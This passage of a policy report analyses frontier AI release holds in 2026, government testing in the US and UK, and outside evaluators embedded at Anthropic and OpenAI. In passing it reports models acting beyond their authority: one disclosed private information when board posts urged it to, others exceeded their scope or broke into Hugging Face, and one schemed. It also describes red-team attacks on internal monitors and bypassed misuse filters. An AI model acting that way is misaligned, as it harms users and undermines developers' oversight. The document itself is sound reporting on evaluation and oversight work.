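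Keeping those customers could be worth more than the $10 million, since a company that rebuilds its products around a rival's model may not return. Many customers would also have chosen the cheaper model even if GPT-6.1 Astra had been available, so holding it back lost OpenAI little of their money. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore probably reduced OpenAI's losses from waiting somewhat, though GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, probably reduced them more.

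The substitutes also carried risks, since a less capable model can do less damage but does not necessarily behave better. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical and gave it the safeguards it had used for the previous generation. In a test where posts on a message board urged models to take unauthorised actions, such as disclosing private information, GPT-6 Sol did so in 11% of the cases where it found the board, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

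### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's delays in an essay on 30 November, and news reports differed on what the company had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release. KTVU, citing the Associated Press, mentioned only a training delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described a pause in general release and a separate postponement of the next model's early training from November to January.

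The passages Johnson quotes from the essay best fit the Scripps News version. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The quoted passage gives no length for this pause. Amodei also wrote that the company had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. The six weeks seem to apply to the training run, which Anthropic may postpone further if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

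Anthropic paused releases because of a known fault. Amodei wrote that "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He described the training delay, however, as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular risk. Anthropic planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

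None of these accounts credits an outside finding. By then METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture had evaluators working inside Anthropic, so one of them may have contributed to the judgement about the filters. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. That faster pace is a reason to slow down, but it doesn't show that a filter is inadequate.

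Earlier outside findings may have had a delayed effect. Fable 5's filters were bypassed in June and a suspension followed, so Anthropic had good reason to expect that releasing a stronger model with weak filters could be expensive. This is an inference, and Amodei does not mention it in his quoted remarks.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The stock market valued it at $2 trillion on the first day and at around $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay. Amodei announced what he called "costly delays" only eleven days after the sale. That makes the pause more impressive, since new shareholders rarely welcome delays, but less so given that Anthropic had just raised enough money to afford the wait. The reports do not give the date when the release pause started, so it is unclear whether Anthropic decided on it before or after the share sale.

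### How much the holds prove

Commercial pressure does not always determine release decisions. If revenue had been the only consideration, OpenAI would have had little reason to choose the stricter rating for GPT-6 Astra or give up an October launch, and Anthropic would have been unlikely to tell new investors that it was holding back products. Caution can also be good for business, since a hold can prevent an embarrassing incident and even work as advertising, as with AP's headline "OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable". But these benefits were much less certain than the lost sales.

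The cases provide less evidence of what the companies would do if waiting hurt their business more. The known delays lasted weeks, and both companies kept selling other strong models. Johnson also reads Amodei's essay as suggesting that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it, and that Anthropic intended the pause to encourage a wider halt. Neither company has shown that it would accept losing its place among the leading developers.

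The standard the companies applied is also unclear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after an outside evaluator had found that it exceeded its authorised scope, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests reportedly showed much the same behaviour. The newer model may have behaved worse, or the September incidents may have made OpenAI more careful. OpenAI may also trust its own tests more than other people's, which would be understandable but would leave outside evaluators with little influence. Choosing between these explanations would require the GPT-6.1 Astra results, but none of the reports on the hold includes figures.

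OpenAI's published commitments do not fill this gap. OpenAI promised in Astra's system card not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not specify the limit. In the quoted remarks, Amodei also did not define the standard that Anthropic's filters had failed to meet.

Without such details, outsiders may be unable to tell a delay for safety from one caused by a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product. A developer could let others check its claim by publishing the test result that stopped the release, the result it required, and the result for the model it eventually launched. For OpenAI, that would mean reporting how often GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded their instructions in the same test, ideally one that an outside evaluator could repeat.

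## Government testers in Washington and London

Government testers don't need AI developers as paying customers, and they can use classified knowledge that most private evaluators lack. But they can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and they depend on political support at home. In 2026 the US testing centre lost its director and stopped publishing evaluations, while the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

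### What governments can offer

The British government committed £240 million to UK AISI in 2025, and the institute's budget is about £66 million a year, according to reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. Because the government funds it, the institute doesn't lose a contract when it reports an unwelcome finding.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute recruits from British intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies. Former intelligence staff may know which methods hostile states use, which a private firm would have to guess. The UK government says the institute also shares its findings with national security partners and other governments. If the institute finds that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of system, officials can start protecting those systems even if the developer launches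 on schedule.

UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and the companies then try to fix them, according to The Star. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) reports that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The centre says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Most of these accounts come from the testers themselves, and they describe repairs but no delayed launches.

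Like private evaluators, government testers depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, and outsiders might not notice if the developer withheld it. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given UK AISI early access, the minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

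### The American testing agreements

The US centre began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

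The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and at first favoured rapid development with few restrictions. Its position had shifted by 5 May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms.

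Critics of the new agreements worried about delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that review before release could slow innovation to the pace of the federal government. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted any review to take a few days or weeks. A voluntary agreement limits the risk of delay because the developer can still launch when it likes.

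### Executive Order 14409

According to The Next Web, a draft order would have required a 90-day review before release, but President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The order he signed instead on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks only for voluntary cooperation.

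The order's testing provisions apply to a "covered frontier model", which it defines by advanced hacking ability alone. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceives its users, would not qualify on those grounds. The threshold may also be classified, in which case outsiders could not check how strict it is.

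Developers may give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. That maximum is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before general release. Some news reports left out this distinction and described the period as 30 days before release.

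The order does not let officials hold a release because of an adverse test result. It sets no pass mark and does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, it leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive said the government could use the Defense Production Act, for example, to affect a release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls against Fable 5.

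The order also gave CAISI, which had two years of testing experience, no role of its own. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the process. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which would act through the director of NIST.

Anthropic called the order an important step. OpenAI went further and proposed making CAISI tests mandatory for the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder. OpenAI would lose some freedom under such a rule, but its rivals would also have to wait for their tests.

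### How voluntary the process was

By late June the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about the limited rollout and said the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the suspension of Fable 5, but the suspension showed OpenAI what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government.

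OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework promised in the order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The agencies still had until the start of August to design it. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise the process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the process would cover only closed models, which remain under their developers' control.

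This exception for open models is not in the order's text, and it is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because developers cannot recall published weights. The exception does protect American open-weight developers from a delay that their Chinese competitors would not face.

The government also became involved in choosing who could use new models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. The order provides only for developers to collaborate with the government in selecting partners. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes a US official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope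 of releases rest entirely with the companies".

That statement describes the order correctly, but OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 in a way it did not want, so the companies evidently did not feel entirely free. The requests also left no public record of what the government had found or what would satisfy it. A formal power to hold a release would at least have needed a stated legal basis.

### The US centre in November 2026

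CAISI changed its name again in the autumn, after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre has had no permanent head since July. In April, the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting head since then.

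The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) describes a small agency that had largely gone silent. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It had stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began asking why. The article gives no explanation, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

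Two unnamed former officials told the news agency that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an October account, though the details differ. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

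Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others reply, reasonably, that a centre close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps more money. The centre cannot do much testing on $10 million a year, and a finding that reaches a senior official may affect a release more than a published report that nobody has to act on. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that developers listen when the White House asks for something.

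There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but outsiders could not detect such a change while the centre publishes nothing. The benefits of closeness to the White House are also still only hoped for, and there are no reports of a larger budget under the new arrangement. Resuming publication would answer much of the criticism without moving the centre away from the White House.

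### Which models UK AISI did not get

In September 2026 the main threat to UK AISI's work came from the US government. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the office of the National Cyber Director, Cairncross, who was reportedly also helping to manage the American tester.

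Some reports said that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model. The evidence is much better for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the start of September, than for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September.

| Model | Did UK AISI have it before launch? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | A letter from the institute's director and Anthropic's own announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The director's letter and OpenAI's system card |
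| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly not | Press reports, without confirmation from Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Press reports of the White House request |

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. He added that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, and that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release. On Opus 5.5, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relies on Politico's account of the request to withhold the model, which does not prove that the company did so. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by the time of publication.

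It is also unclear when the White House first made the request. A senior US official told Politico that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before they went to partners abroad. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so US officials had either finished reviewing it by then or did not apply the policy to it.

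OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. But it had said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, both at home and abroad. British officials played down the dispute, and the government said the institute continued to work closely with Washington and both companies.

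### Whether access has resumed

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, describes this as a reversal of American policy. The Telegraph reported the change first and credited Narayan's lobbying. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

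Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement alone did not establish that the institute had regained what it had lost.

The institute's 1 December results covered a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI was sharing such models again. There is no comparable public evidence for Anthropic, which had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November.

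The restored access may not last. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable it was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation.

### Commercial pressure, national rivalry and political control

Commercial pressure explains little of the British dispute. UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three working days, so leaving the institute out would have saved Anthropic hardly any time. Anthropic did have a commercial reason to comply with the White House, because the June suspension had cost it almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales. But a company under no market pressure might also have complied, because the demand came from a government.

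National rivalry fits the dispute better. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the United States as in a race it intends to win, and the official who spoke to Politico in defense of the request began by saying the developers were American companies. There is also a sound security argument for the request. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American systems, officials may want to fix them before any foreign government, even an ally's, uses the model.

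The security argument is strongest for Mythos 5.1, which was available only to selected US organisations. It is much weaker for a model about to go on general sale, because anyone in Britain could soon use it, although testers sometimes get versions with fewer safeguards than customers do. Excluding UK AISI means that one of the best-equipped testers starts work on such a model only after launch, too late for its findings to change the release decision.

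Political control is a separate problem, and it does not necessarily favour the companies. In June the administration suspended one developer's models and limited another's, which does not fit well with the critics' fear that CAISSI will defer to the industry. It fits better with Toh's worry about secrecy and discretion. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Staff who report to his White House might choose to study less awkward questions without being ordered to, and outsiders would find that as hard to see as a developer's narrow testing scope.

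Public funding protects a tester from losing a customer, but not from a minister or president who can cut its budget or replace its head. carvao proposes that Congress define which models need testing, set time limits for reviews and require some public reporting. Such a law would protect CAISSI from changes of administration better than agreements and executive orders do.

Britain cannot solve its problem that way, because the leading developers are American. It could require testing for models sold in Britain, but a developer could then delay its launch there. Several evaluators with different backers offer some protection. METR tested Mythos 5.1 when UK AISI could not, though METR lacks the institute's staff and its links to the intelligence agencies.

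## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on company premises, with company computers and access to some internal systems. Evaluators had asked for this because testing in the last days before a launch reveals little about how a developer uses its models internally and leaves little time to fix problems. The early exercises led to some fixes, but no evaluator is known to have gained a say over a release, and each company still decides how much each evaluator sees.

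### What a test before launch leaves out

A developer's staff often use a model for weeks before anyone else does. Anthropic's employees had worked with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. During that time a model can write code and run experiments on the company's systems, and an evaluator who arrives a week before launch has missed most of this internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before deployment does not adequately manage the risk.

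The protections for internal use are also separate from the model. The value of a developer's monitors, for example, depends on which internal agents they cover, how much they miss, and whether anyone acts on their alerts. An evaluator who can only send requests to the model and read its answers can't check any of this.

Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators get roughly the access of employees who do similar work. They want evaluators to examine the monitors, the restrictions on internal agents, and the model's alignment throughout its life. Working on site also lets a company show evaluators sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, and lets evaluators ask staff about anything unexpected.

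METR has also tried a less intrusive method. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than single models, and planned to repeat the assessments periodically instead of waiting for launches. But a company's description of its monitors is weaker evidence of how well they work than an attempt to get past them.

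### The first exercises

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since patched. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version.

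Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, so the exercise came too late to affect that release. But it tested part of the company's argument that the model was safe to use, which Apollo's pre-launch tests could not do.

METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to the broadcaster CNA, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. The evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published a summary on 22 October.

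The pilot ended 23 days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the findings helped it strengthen safeguards while it was expanding the monitoring system, so the pilot may have made Astra's internal use somewhat safer. The public learned of the weaknesses seven weeks after the launch. OpenAI had the full 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

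During the same summer, METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report, says three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned for two, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

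The researchers praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They had edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting and redacting the report. This is unusually direct evidence that reliance on a company's goodwill can affect what an evaluator publishes.

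### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards slowing AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that each frontier company give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

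Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority from the state, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges points out. Amodei's proposal also gave evaluators no power to approve or delay a release.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

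- Evaluators keep full editorial control. They are not owned or governed by an AI company, do no other significant business with the company they assess, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
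- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and can rely on their funding after an unflattering result.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

These conditions set strict requirements for access and publication, but a company could meet all five and still ignore every finding when it decides on a release. Charnock and colleagues go slightly further, asking the developer to publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and then report on its progress. This would not bind the company either, but outsiders could see if it failed to act.

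Publication was the hardest point to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

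### Anthropic's three tiers

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead show this material to evaluators, who could publish their conclusions and evidence.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover.

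METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the third also get employee-like access.

SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator new to confidential material. But during the trial, the company can block the evaluator's reports, and the evaluator has to avoid annoying the company because it will decide whether to move the evaluator up a tier.

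### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November and linked them to its promise of independent assessment in the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will try to confirm or refute four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Four months is a large improvement on the three days Apollo had with a near-final Astra. The claims also address the weakest part of the case for releasing Astra, which was that its good alignment made up for it being harder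 to monitor.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, although the assessment is smaller than it had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal computations of AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

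An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and careless remarks, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm a true statement that Apollo cannot otherwise prove.

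Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. An employee outside the approved group who thought a release was unsafe therefore couldn't tell Apollo in confidence.

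### The terms compared

METR takes no payment from AI companies. It relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The published terms for OpenAI's other assessors are less complete, so the last column is based mainly on Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic, March | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's agreements of November |
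|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Some internal monitoring and security systems | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Similar to internal risk teams, except architecture, customer data and privileged material | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records; approved staff for some assessors |
| Duration | Three weeks | Three weeks | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo; not reported for others |
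| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors; not reported for Redwood | METR's donors | METR's donors; not reported for others |
| Who may publish | METR published a short account | The evaluators, but only a broad summary | METR, without a veto on its findings | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions |
| What the company may redact | Not reported | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
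| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Not reported | No | Yes, and question them | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Say over a release | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic's October agreement with METR comes closest to the forum's conditions. METR has no financial stake in the result and controls its own conclusions. But withholding the architecture goes beyond the exceptions the signatories would accept. It could also matter for safety, for example if the design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

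OpenAI signed up more evaluators than Anthropic, but its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic's evaluators also cover biological weapons, so neither company's evaluation is clearly broader. Under the reported terms, neither company promises evaluators direct contact with its board, or funding to continue their work if the company ends the relationship after an unwelcome report.

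OpenAI falls further short on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

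Altman had promised "employee-like access", and these terms do not provide it. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but the restrictions he objects to are real. The agreements may be a first step towards fulfilling the pledge, as OpenAI suggests. Mowshowitz welcomed them as worthwhile work with credible partners, but agreed that they did not fulfil the pledge.

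### Evaluators with other business

Two of the evaluators have commercial ties that METR lacks. Anthropic said in September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses, so an unfavourable finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says independence and transparency are critical, but the forum's signatories would exclude any evaluator with significant other business with the developer. Anthropic could reduce the problem by limiting Faculty to technical testing and having METR judge the overall risk.

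Goodfire has ties to both companies. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an IT之家 report citing The Information, says an OpenAI executive discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more as an independent company selling to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's new role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can still make models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check on OpenAI.

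METR's ties to AI companies are social rather than commercial. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify evaluators with such ties. His warning is fair, but few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know each other. A company or donor could widen the pool by funding evaluators from security, auditing and other fields.

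### Trade secrets and staff who move on

Both companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. An evaluator who has watched a training run may remember which methods worked, even without taking any documents. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees observe the embedded teams and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator may take certain jobs.

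These worries are reasonable. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems in a second incident. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Keeping the work on company computers, as OpenAI did during the pilot, reduces this risk without limiting what evaluators can conclude.

Outsiders find it harder to assess limits on information, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI may restrict what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should either give evaluators what they request or tell them its specific reason for refusing. An evaluator could then publish how many requests the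 developer refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, without revealing any secrets.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process. He says six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

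The number of evaluators matters less if they know where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 records of agent activity shows serious misbehaviour, and that six evaluators each read 1,000 records chosen at random. They have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one serious case. Doubling the team raises this to about 70%. If employees or good search tools instead direct the original six to records where one in 1,000 shows serious misbehaviour, the chance is over 99%.

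This is a good argument for employee-like access, and it makes OpenAI's limits on conversations more serious than they may seem. But an evaluator who searches only where the company's staff suggest will miss whatever the staff don't know about or want to hide, so METR and Apollo would need to combine directed searches with some random samples. Even then, six people could examine only a few areas well, so a report that finds no problems should not count as approval of the whole company.

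### Influence over releases, or dependence

Embedded evaluators have so far had more visible influence on internal safeguards than on releases. The companies say both early exercises led to repairs, but no published evidence connects either exercise to a delayed, narrower or cancelled launch.

Working inside a company could still help evaluators influence a release. If they find a problem during training, the company can fix it before promising customers a release date. The company would also find it harder to dismiss a finding by claiming that outsiders don't understand its systems. Working inside Anthropic might have let Apollo check the company's explanation for Claude Opus 4's scheming before the model launched.

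But evaluators also have more to lose. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. The AI company also has something to lose, because expelling a team after announcing its arrival would attract attention. It could more easily narrow the next assignment or choose a less critical evaluator, and outsiders might not notice.

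The agreement with Anthropic probably increases METR's influence more than its dependence. METR already relied on Anthropic for access to unreleased models, and it now has deeper access, its own funding and the right to publish without approval. The balance is less clear at OpenAI. The assessors will learn much more than they could before, but OpenAI has more control over whom they talk to and which evidence they can publish.

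The most useful evidence of evaluators' influence would be a dated record of what they found, what the company had planned at that point, and what it then did. If a company repeatedly postponed or restricted models after such findings, before any incident or government order, that would show that the evaluators had influence. An evaluator could also give its opinion in writing before each launch and publish it afterwards, so that readers could compare the advice with the decision.

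An evaluator's dependence on the company would be easiest to detect after a damaging report. Renewal of the evaluator's contract with the same access would be good evidence of independence, while a sudden loss of access would suggest dependence. OpenAI may provide an early example, because it has preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. METR could then check the repairs that it and Redwood could not verify in October, and publish whether they worked.

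## What company frameworks and laws require

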